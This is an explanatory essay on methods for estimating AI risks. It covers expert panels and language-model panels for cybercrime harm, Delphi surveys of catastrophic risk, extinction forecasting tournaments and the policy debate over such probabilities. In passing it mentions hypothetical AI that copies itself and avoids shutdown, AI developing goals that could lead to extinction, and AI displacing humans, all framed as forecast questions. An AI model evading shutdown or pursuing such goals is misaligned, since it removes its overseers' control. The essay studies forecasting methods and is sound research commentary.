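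The errors are probably correlated. An expert who thinks AI is very useful to criminals is likely to give higher estimates for all four numbers. The December method allows for this by taking all the factors in each draw from the same expert. It doesn't allow for links between the factors, although Murray and colleagues acknowledge that more criminals would probably attack if attacks succeeded more often. They also warn that the method is likely to underestimate the total when a few enormous losses make up much of the harm.

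Splitting up the harm is still useful, because comparisons are more reliable than totals. Suppose AI raises the number of attackers by 20%, attempts by 50%, the success rate by 30% and the loss per success by 10%. The total rises by a factor of 1.2 × 1.5 × 1.3 × 1.1, or about 2.6. That factor is the same whether there were 100 attackers to begin with or 300, so doubts about the starting values cancel out. The extra attempts contribute the most, so a defender knows where to look first. The comparison doesn't help a government that wants to know whether losses will exceed a fixed dollar limit, because it needs the total.

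Splitting a risk into steps can go too far. Experts can often judge a whole step from past outcomes, such as how often a given kind of attacker gets in. If the organiser breaks that step into many smaller ones, the experts have to imagine particular routes, may leave some out, and may each picture a different one. The work is also slow, and according to Murray and colleagues, one complete risk model can take specialists up to a month part-time.

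*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine types of attack. Nine human experts estimated the factors for one type, and language models playing the role of experts estimated them for the rest. The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because such quantities have no upper limit. They also disagreed more when the hypothetical AI was more capable.

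In seven of the nine models, the AI available at the time raised the estimated harm. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and their checks on the method are modest. In one check, they altered three of twelve probabilities before sending them to a reviewer, who objected to all three. This suggests that a knowledgeable reader will notice a badly wrong number, but a test with one reviewer and three planted errors can't show that the remaining numbers are right.

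### What 272 experts meant by "catastrophic"

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts, conducted between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to AI-assisted weapons. For each risk in their own area, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years.

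If companies and governments added no new safeguards, the experts' average probability of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. If companies and governments took "pragmatic" measures, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%.

These figures depend heavily on what "catastrophic" means. The scale covered ten areas of harm, and an outcome counted as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, a financial loss of $100 billion, a total surveillance state or a global breakdown of trust. These thresholds are very unequal. If a government valued each life at $10 million, a million deaths would equal a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. The scale describes a $100 billion loss as the beginning of "economic collapse", but that is only about a thousandth of the world's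 yearly output.

AI could cause $100 billion in losses without anything most people would call a catastrophe. GovAI estimated that all cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, or $2.5 trillion over five years, so a 4% increase due to AI would add $100 billion. The scale doesn't specify whether losses may add up over several years or must come from one event. One panelist also asked whether to count all harm involving AI or only the harm beyond what would have happened without it. Two experts who both answered 10% may therefore have had different events in mind.

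Saeri and colleagues recognise much of this problem. They originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it when six experts who tested the survey pointed out that some risks already cause more damage than that. The change left a gap in the scale: a loss of $50 billion is too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic". They also concede that irreversible authoritarian rule might belong alongside 100 million deaths instead of one million.

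In the later rounds, experts could read one another's reasons and change their answers, and 214 of the 272 completed all three rounds. The survey filled in each person's earlier answers to save time, which also made it easy to leave them unchanged. By the end, the panel broadly agreed on who was most exposed to many of the risks and who should deal with them, but still disagreed sharply about how likely a catastrophe was. More rounds might not have helped, because experts who picture different events can exchange reasons for a long time without realizing that they are picturing different events.

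### Whether the 18 probabilities fit together

Someone who reads that 18 risks each have at least a 10% chance of catastrophe may want to know the chance of at least one catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for this, and the individual estimates allow a wide range of answers. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a probability of exactly 10%, the chance would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If they all tended to happen together, it could be as low as 21.5%, the highest estimate for any single risk.

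The risks overlap. "Dangerous capabilities" includes AI that could help people develop weapons, and "weapons and cyberattacks" includes people using AI to develop them, so one disaster could count under both headings. Different people also rated different risks, so the 24 averages don't describe any one person's view. An organiser could partly fix this by also asking every expert how likely it is that at least one of the catastrophes will happen.

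Comparisons with other panels are also inconclusive. Saeri and colleagues say their results are broadly within a factor of ten of estimates on forecasting platforms, but for a risk of 10%, that range runs from 1% to 100%. Forecasting tournaments have given probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for far worse events, such as 800 million deaths. The earlier survey on biological risk is somewhat more comparable. Its median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 1.5% if AI matched top virologists, which comes to about 7% over five years. The new panel gave 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. Both figures could be right, because the 21% also covers costly cyberattacks, but nobody can tell how much of it comes from events with mass deaths.

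Even in 2030, it will be hard to tell whether the panel's estimates were right. Losses and deaths can be counted, although people may dispute how many AI caused, but no statistical office measures a "global loss of privacy". Even agreement that none of the 18 catastrophes had happened might not settle the question. The panel's figures imply a 15% chance or less of that outcome if the risks were independent, but the chance could be as high as 78% if they tended to occur together, and the panel could then fairly say it had expected the outcome.

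The 10% line matters because people may treat it as a safety limit. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's public summary, argues that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under most established risk-management frameworks. The frameworks the study cites for this come from dam safety, where engineers can inspect the dam and study past failures. A more cautious footnote in the study itself describes the figures as summaries of belief and warns that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across the line.

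The ranking of the risks is uncertain too. False information came fifth by average severity, with a 12.8% chance of catastrophe (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 18.1%). Dangerous capabilities came first, with an interval from 16.9% to 26.4%, so even these two overlap slightly. Only 34 people rated environmental harm, one of the five risks that stayed above 10% with safeguards. The intervals account only for chance differences in who was on the panel, not for the possibility that people who volunteer to assess a risk are more worried about it than other experts.

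The experts on the panel said that AI developers and governments should do the most to address the risks. This is an opinion about what people ought to do. A survey is a reasonable way to collect opinions of this kind, which don't require a track record of accurate forecasts.

### Language models as panelists

An organiser who finds expert panels too slow or expensive might ask language models instead. Lorenz and Fritz built panels from five copies of the same model, each with a different role, such as threat analyst or compliance officer. After the first round, a language model acting as mediator summarised the answers, and the panelists revised their own. Repeating the March 2025 workshop with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 took five minutes and cost $1.69.

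Nobody knows the true answers to the workshop's questions, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panels on something they could check. They hid one AI system's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked the panel to estimate it from the other systems' scores and descriptions. Panels using GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 missed by about 4.5 to 6 percentage points on average, while predicting the other systems' average score missed by 12 to 20. The panels did well, but the test shows skill at comparing AI systems, which may not carry over to judgments about criminals. It also used only one round, so it doesn't show whether discussion helped.

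On the workshop's questions, GPT-5.1's panel differed from Group A by an average of 5 percentage points, and Claude's by 13. The two human groups differed from each other by 17. Nobody knows whether Group A was right, so agreement with it doesn't show that a panel was accurate.

The models' panels differed much more on quantities. Lorenz and Fritz also repeated the December 2025 study's questions about extortion attacks. The table gives the median answers for the most capable AI the panels considered. Total attempts are the product of the first two columns.

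| | Attackers | Attempts per attacker in a year | Total attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values, without AI | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Human experts | 30 | 400 | 12,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 27 | 310 | 8,370 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 175 | 900 | 157,500 |

After only two of the four factors, the two models' totals differ almost 19-fold. Their written reasons didn't explain the gap. Both included the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a crowded criminal market, but differed on how tight those limits were. An organiser who sees this in a human panel could ask the panellists to put a number on the limit itself.

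Another disagreement came from the wording. The human experts had a worksheet saying that 30% of victims pay, and that those who do pay $550,000 on average. The question asked for the average payment across successful attacks. The humans took this to mean the average among victims who paid, as the researchers intended. Four of the five panelists in each model's panel multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000. In a chain that already includes the chance of payment as a separate step, that reading would make the total more than three times too low. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every panelist started close to $550,000.

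Discussion made one of these panels worse. Only one Claude panelist read the original question as intended, and it answered $575,000. After the mediator's summary showed that this was unusually high, the panelist cut its estimate to $275,000. Human experts can give way to a mistaken majority too, so an organiser should ask people who change their answers what argument changed their mind.

Giving five copies of one model different roles added little variety to their answers. After discussion, answers to the extortion questions differed by an average of 0.5 percentage points between roles on the same model, compared with 4.4 points between different models in the same role. Five copies of one model are therefore little more useful than one, and a panel of different models would be better.

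For now, such a panel may be most useful as a rehearsal. For a few dollars, an organiser can find out that a question can be read in two ways before any expert spends an afternoon on it. Two of the nine people at the March workshop misread their question, and a rehearsal might have caught the problem.

### Which links suit experts and which suit data

These studies show which steps of a harm the experts disagree about, though none shows that its panel's numbers are accurate. Knowing where experts disagree helps an organiser decide where to use a panel and where to collect data. The table applies this to the four-factor chain, with the AI's ability added as a first link.

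| Link in the chain | Where data should come first | What to ask a panel |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI can do | A test of the model | Whether the test resembles the real task |
| Number of attackers | Police and security firms' records | Whether AI will draw in people who lacked the skills before |
| Attempts per attacker | Security firms' records | Which parts of the work AI will speed up |
| Success rate | Past cases, and trials of people with and without AI | How defenders will respond |
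| Loss per success | Insurance claims and company accounts | Whether attackers will move on to larger victims |

Data are most valuable for the numbers of attackers and attempts, because experts disagree most about quantities and an error in either number directly affects the total. Many victims never report an attack, but even incomplete records show whether numbers are rising. A trial could do more than another panel to settle the argument between Groups A and B about the success rate. Murray and colleagues reached the same conclusion after the workshop, and recommended measuring how much AI helps people over building more competition-style benchmarks.

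Panels are better suited to the questions in the last column, which are about how people will react to something new. Past records can't fully answer these questions, and experts may know things the records leave out. It is best to ask experts for a ratio, such as how many times more attempts there will be, and multiply it by a starting value from the data.

Some of those ratios can be checked. One of the December risk models predicts that extortion attempts per attacker will rise substantially once AI can solve nearly all of a second cybersecurity benchmark, BountyBench. Murray and colleagues expect the rise to be large enough for security firms to notice. If AI reaches that level without such a rise, the model is probably wrong. But AI may not be the only cause of any rise, because criminals, defenders and AI models will all have changed in the meantime. The researchers also want to record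 predictions for cybersecurity trials before the results are known, as forecasters did for the novice laboratory trial.

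## Long-range and extinction questions

Researchers have carefully asked panels, several times, whether AI will wipe out humanity by 2100. A panel on cyberattacks can start from police figures, but these panels have no comparable data. There is now plenty of evidence about how people arrive at their estimates, but almost none about whose estimates are right.

### The 2022 tournament's forecasts for 2100

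The most elaborate attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the 2022 contest whose participants mostly underestimated AI's benchmark scores. They also forecast two kinds of AI disaster. A *catastrophe* meant that more than 10% of humanity died within five years, and *extinction* meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. The table gives the Forecasting Research Institute's medians for the 88 superforecasters and the 29 or 30 AI experts who answered.

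| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median estimate for extinction by 2100 was eight times the superforecasters'. Participants with low estimates argued that AI would have little reason to hunt down people in remote places, and that humans would defend themselves. Those with high estimates pointed to engineered diseases, among other methods, and noted that an AI might need to succeed only once.

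The gap came mostly from disagreement about what very capable AI would do, rather than whether it would arrive. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median had been about nine times the superforecasters', and it was still six times as high under this assumption.

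The superforecasters gave extinction from any cause a 1% chance, but their medians for AI, nuclear war, pathogens and natural disasters add up to only 0.47%. Medians for separate causes don't have to add up to the median for all causes, and some forecasters may have allowed for dangers nobody has thought of. An organiser who needs consistent estimates should show each participant their own total and let them adjust it.

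The experts were not a random sample of AI researchers either. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that about 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The announcement adds that people who gave high estimates for AI risk tended to do the same for nuclear and biological risks, so some of the disagreement about AI may be disagreement about how fragile the world is.

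### Four months of argument

The tournament paid participants for persuading others, but hardly anyone changed their mind. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence. They think it makes more sense if participants looked for support for what they already believed, and did so more freely when the answer was further in the future. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future, but not for the near future, when events might soon prove them wrong.

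The format may also have been at fault. Participants argued mostly in written comment threads. Some later said that replies could take more than a week and that they hardly knew their teammates. One participant spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast and had forgotten the reasoning by the time feedback came.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions correlated with their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so the results gave an organiser no basis for using short-range accuracy to choose between forecasts about 2100.

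That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because there were so few questions, and some were about events that everyone expected not to happen. The accuracy scores therefore depend heavily on luck, which pushes any correlation towards zero. Superforecasters and experts were also about equally accurate, which left little difference in skill to compare with their beliefs. Short-range skill and long-range judgment may still be linked, but nobody can use this tournament to decide which group to trust. More of its questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the experts at 9%.

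### What 22 people found they disagreed about

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried a smaller and more intensive format, which it calls an adversarial collaboration. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. For eight weeks the participants read, wrote, held video calls and looked for the sources of their disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

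At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.10%. At the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. The discussion explained little of even this small change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

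Participants on each side could summarise the other side's arguments well, so their disagreement was not simply a misunderstanding. The two sides also agreed on more than a reader would infer from the headline numbers.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms humans at over 95% of economically relevant kinds of work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
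| AI causes at least one of several very bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The "very bad outcomes" in the third row include extinction, the loss of half the population, and a collapse in human well-being. Both groups thought such outcomes were quite likely eventually, but the concerned group expected them this century, while the sceptics spread the probability over the whole millennium.

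The institute traced the disagreement to a few questions: how long AI will take to far surpass humans at everything, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. Different starting assumptions underlay these disagreements. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps.

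Because the institute chose people who disagreed strongly, the 167-fold gap doesn't measure how divided experts are in general. The useful result is the list of disagreements. Researchers can study some of them now, such as how often AI systems develop dangerous goals.

### Wording effects

An extinction estimate can also depend on how the organiser asks for it. When the institute surveyed members of the public, those who answered in odds ("1 in ...") gave extinction risks about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. People asked for a percentage may think of numbers between 1 and 99, while odds may remind them of lotteries. An institute employee, replying to readers of the announcement, was surprised by the size of the effect but expected it to be smaller among superforecasters and experts, who are more used to probabilities or already have a view. That is plausible,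 but even if the effect were a thousand times weaker, the two formats would still produce estimates that differ by a factor of a thousand. An organiser could easily test this by asking half of an expert panel for odds and the other half for percentages.

Experts' forecasts depend on how the question is defined. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, AI researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans by 2047, but every *occupation* only by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. Respondents probably pictured different things when answering the two questions, and quoting only one date could make the same researchers seem to expect such machines much sooner or much later.

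More precise wording can create its own difficulties. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel when most panelists would agree that a certain kind of commercial AI system existed. The system would have to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

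The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it would, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

Reporting this as "experts expect AGI by 2050" would be misleading, because the 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Including that chance, the probability of AGI is about 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 50%) and about 60% by 2065, so the experts' even-odds date is somewhere between those two years. The question is also about what panelists will *say*, so answering it means forecasting their opinions as well as the technology.

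An earlier question to the same panel shows how much that can matter. According to *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the organisers asked what percentage of panelists in 2030 would describe AI progress as "rapid", but reported the answers as if they were the probability of rapid progress. Suppose an expert is certain that progress will be moderate but that 20% of the panel will call it rapid. The expert would correctly answer 20%, and the organisers would report this as a 20% chance of rapid progress, even though the expert thinks the chance is 0%.

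### The case against using these numbers in policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should disregard all estimates of the probability of extinction by AI. They don't object to forecasting extinction as research. But they think a government that restricts what people can do, for instance by stopping companies from publishing their models, should be able to justify the restriction to the people it burdens. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways, and that all three fail for extinction by AI.

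#### Induction

The first way to estimate a probability is to count past cases. A car insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers, and choosing a slightly different group might change the estimate by 20%, which the insurer can tolerate. For human extinction by AI, Narayanan and Kapoor think the available comparisons are so remote that they provide no evidence about whether people will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

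Freitas-Groff tried to make such comparisons anyway in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*. The starting probability that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one chooses and combines the reference classes. The table gives fifty-year estimates for four of the classes.

| Reference class | Lowest and highest estimate | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Species that died out after a far more intelligent species appeared | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
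| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Damage done by AI systems so far | 0 to 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Other possible causes of human extinction, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% |

The averages in the first and last rows differ by a factor of more than a thousand, and each comparison has an obvious weakness. People are designing AI and can test it, whereas mammoths did not design humans. An advanced AI might also make plans, which an asteroid can't do.

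A single class can also give very different answers. No invention has ever caused human extinction, but it would be rash to conclude that the risk is zero, so Freitas-Groff uses a standard statistical rule. If *n* threatening inventions have come and gone without causing extinction, the rule puts the risk from the next one at:

0.5 / (*n* + 1)

Counting the same history as seven broad categories of invention gives 6.3%, while counting it as 81 separate inventions gives 0.6%. These figures roughly match the two ends of Freitas-Groff's range.

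Freitas-Groff acknowledges the objection that each side will pick the reference class that suits it, but thinks the exercise is still informative because it shows what a high or low estimate depends on. The highest figures, for example, depend on comparing AI's effect on humans with humans' effect on other animals. This helps people understand the dispute, but a minister who asks for a number will still get a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

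#### Deduction

The second way is to calculate the probability from a reliable model. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this works for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how much rarer larger ones are, so they can estimate how often very large ones occur. Physicists can work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide.

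AI has no comparable theory. Some researchers have estimated when AGI will arrive by assuming it needs about as much computation as a human brain, but their assumptions are much shakier than those about asteroids. The estimates also don't address whether people would lose control of AGI.

#### Subjective estimates

The remaining basis for an extinction forecast is the forecaster's judgment. People can reasonably trust a number from a forecaster with a good enough record, even without a full explanation. But when Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that tournament participants had given, they found speculation that anyone might produce. The estimates were correspondingly scattered. A quarter of the AI experts put extinction by 2100 at 12% or more and a quarter at 0.25% or less, while three quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less.

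Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that any track record could show who is good at such forecasts. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. They calculate that, if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a trillion questions to be 95% confident that the better forecaster would get the better Brier score.

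The figure of a trillion questions assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would affect both scores equally, and about 100,000 questions would be enough. If all the questions were about events with a true probability below 1%, the number would fall to about a thousand. An insurer might have that many rare events to score, but nobody has a thousand questions about rare AI disasters, and a forecaster who was good at predicting floods might not be good at predicting those. The conclusion therefore holds because the relevant cases don't exist, although skill at predicting rare events could be detected in principle.

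Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI is extremely powerful are more likely to work on it or forecast it. The make-up of the tournament's expert group gives this some support. Scoring rules can also favour high numbers, since they reward forecasters for reporting the average of the probabilities they consider possible. Someone torn equally between 0.01% and 10% should report about 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside reasons why estimates might be too low, because they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom.

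### A forecaster's reply

Molly Hickman, who worked on the tournament's data before moving to Metaculus, has defended putting numbers on such events. She points out that people who refuse to give a probability usually make a forecast anyway, in vaguer words. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and Hickman asks how large they think the increase would be.

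This criticism is fair. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can know whether a policy would raise or lower it. The burden of proof might justify a government's decision not to restrict AI, but it can't support the claim that restrictions would make things worse.

Hickman's second argument is that a series of forecasts is useful even without a clear reference class. On 15 December 2021, Metaculus's users gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. Their forecast rose to 45% by 28 January and to 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February, after weeks of contradictory commentary in the press. But there were many past invasions to compare, satellite images showed the troops, and the question was settled within three months. The example shows that crowds can forecast some unusual events, which Narayanan and Kapoor accept, but it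 is little evidence that they can forecast extinction.

A third argument is that numbers show how a person's beliefs relate to each other. Hickman imagines someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack shutting down the US power grid for a day at 1%. If the attack happened, this person would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk implies an overall risk of at least 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the starting estimate. The error supports Hickman's argument, since nobody could have caught it if the person had called the extinction risk "negligible" and the attack "unlikely".

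Hickman suggests watching who is repeatedly wrong about AI in the short run and trusting them less about the long run. So far, the tournament's near-zero correlations do not support this.

Narayanan and Kapoor make the stronger argument, that a government should not act on the *level* of these estimates. No one has shown that 3% is a better answer than 0.38%, so a policy that makes sense at only one of those figures has no firm basis. Hickman is right that the numbers are worth collecting for other purposes, such as finding inconsistencies and seeing which events would change people's minds.

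### Looking for nearer questions

The last of those purposes suggests a way to bring part of the extinction question into the middle band. An organiser can ask which events before 2030 would most change people's estimates for 2100, then have a panel forecast those events.

For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters between May 2022 and October 2023. Each estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named plausible events that would substantially change that estimate. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with precise resolution rules. A separate group of eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was, and how likely they would consider extinction if it did or didn't happen.

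The researchers scored each question by its *value of information*, which depends on how much an answer would change the forecaster's prediction and how likely that answer is. An alien landing might change everyone's mind about many things, but it is so unlikely that asking about it has little value. On their scale, 100% is the value of learning for certain whether the extinction will happen.

The best question overall, about AI causing large-scale deaths by 2050 and authorities failing to respond effectively, scored 6.3%. The best one resolving by 2030 scored 3.6%. It asks whether AI systems will seriously restrict many people's lives in some country, for example by keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. None of the popular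 questions scored above 0.3%. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms.

Nine times a very small number is still small. The ratings came from eight people, all relatively sceptical about AI risk, who made difficult forecasts quickly. The platforms' users had also chosen their questions for other reasons, so the comparison wasn't very demanding. The method measures how much people *expect* to change their minds. It assumes that they can predict their own reactions and that changing their minds would bring them closer to the truth.

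The adversarial collaboration used a similar measure. Its best question for bringing the two sides together was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

#### A worked example

Bayes' rule helps to explain why one result does so little. It can be written in terms of odds, where a probability of 20% is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25:

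new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if catastrophe is coming / chance of the result if it isn't)

Suppose a sceptic and a concerned forecaster start from the collaboration's final medians of 0.12% and 20%. Suppose also, with invented figures, that both see a 90% chance that evaluators will find dangerous abilities by 2030 if AI is going to cause a catastrophe, and a 30% chance if it isn't. Finding those abilities by then would triple each person's odds of catastrophe, and not finding them would divide those odds by seven.

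| | Sceptic | Concerned forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Estimated chance of the finding | 30% | 42% |
| New estimate if evaluators find the abilities | 0.36% | 43% |
| New estimate if they don't | 0.017% | 3.4% |

The finding would more than double the concerned forecaster's estimate and triple the sceptic's, but the gap between them would grow from about 20 percentage points to 43. If evaluators found nothing, the gap would shrink to about three points. In both cases the concerned forecaster's odds would still be about 208 times the sceptic's, because both people multiplied their odds by the same number. The sceptic would need five independent findings of this strength to reach the concerned forecaster's starting estimate.

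Evidence can close the gap in odds only if the two people interpret it differently, for example if the sceptic would find it more surprising. An organiser should therefore ask each participant for both conditional probabilities in the formula, not just an estimate of the final risk. Participants may also discover that their answers are inconsistent with each other, as Hickman's imaginary forecaster would have.

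#### The pace of progress as a signpost

The most obvious 2030 outcome to ask about is how capable AI has become. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel for the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity. The median expert gave 2% by 2100 if AI progress to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. In 2031 the institute could ask the same experts again and compare their new estimates with the ones they gave for the rate of progress that occurred. That would test whether the experts can predict their own future estimates, but not whether either figure is right.

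Forecasts of smaller disasters are easier to score. The same panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050, and, if so, a one-in-four chance that it would happen by 2031. Together these imply a chance of about 15% by 2031. A panel could reasonably work on that question if the organiser defined "AI-driven" in advance. The answer would be useful to a government even if nobody could agree on what it meant for extinction.

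### Scoring people on one another's answers

Another approach is to keep the distant question but change how forecasters are scored. In *reciprocal scoring*, the organiser randomly assigns good forecasters to separate teams and rewards each team for predicting the other's median answer. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, point out that forecasters can get feedback within days on a question that won't resolve for decades. If one team predicts that the other's median for extinction will be 2% and it turns out to be 0.4%, the organiser can score the error at once.

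Reciprocal scoring measures how well people predict other people's answers. It rewards accuracy too only if the teams do not collude, they have no easier way to guess each other's answers than to study the question carefully, and careful study leads people towards the truth. These assumptions are reasonable where evidence is plentiful, and in tests on subjects such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, reciprocal scoring produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that careful study leads people towards the truth about extinction, because there is so little evidence to study.

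The 2022 tournament used a version of the method for all forecasts beyond 2030. Participants predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and the people who were best at this gave lower estimates of risk.

| Median forecast of extinction from AI by 2100 | Whole group | Top fifth at predicting others |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.088% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.24% |

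The top fifth of the experts was only five people, too few to conclude that better judges were less worried. The superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' views. They were no better than the experts at predicting experts' views, and since many superforecasters know one another, they may have known what their friends thought. The people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were, but they could still be right about the danger.

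Published results now make reciprocal scores easier to game. A participant in a new tournament could seek a high score by repeating the published median of 0.38%, and if enough people did the same, the estimates would converge without anyone having learned anything about AI. Karger and colleagues recommend treating reciprocal scores warily and checking them against outcomes, by asking for both kinds of forecast on questions that will eventually resolve. An organiser could do this with new questions about 2030, similar to those above, for which nobody has published a median. If the people who predict their colleagues well also predict 2030 well, there would at last be some evidence for preferring their view of 2100, though only from forecasts over a few years.

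## Policy choices when probabilities are disputed

Governments have to decide what to do about AI long before anyone can show whether 3% or 0.38% was the better estimate of extinction risk. One option is to make companies test their most capable models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. "Should the government require this?" sounds like one question for a panel, but it combines three:

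- *What will governments do?* This is a forecast, such as the chance that a testing law passes by 2028.
- *What would the measure achieve?* This is an estimate of cause and effect, such as how much the law would reduce the damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks.
- *Which outcome is worth having?* This is a value judgment about whether the reduction justifies the costs, the delays and the loss of freedom.

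Suppose two experts agree that a mandatory testing law would delay new models by three months and halve the risk of a serious cyberattack. One supports the law because it would prevent attacks, while the other opposes it because patients would wait longer for drugs that AI helps to discover. Learning more about AI wouldn't show them how to weigh attacks against delays. If the organiser asks only whether the government should act, nobody can tell whether a divided panel disagrees about facts or about priorities.

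### Forecasting what governments will do

The forecast is the easiest part for a panel, because legislatures consider AI bills every year and forecasters can learn from the results. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, count more than 1,200 AI bills that US state lawmakers introduced in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before. Almost 150 of them, or about 12%, became law. That rate is a reasonable starting estimate of a new state bill's chance of passing, although a bill against deepfakes may pass more easily than one that makes companies delay their products.

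The answer also depends on whether the question is about one particular bill or any of several. If ten states each considered a testing bill, and each bill independently had a 12% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or about 72%.

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released both models. An organiser who cares about government control of AI in general should also ask about restrictions after release.

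### Why "if the law passes" is the wrong question

An organiser can't measure a testing law's effect by asking experts how likely serious harm is if the law passes, how likely it is if the law doesn't pass, and subtracting one answer from the other. Governments often pass safety laws because a danger has grown, so a world in which the law passes is probably more dangerous to begin with.

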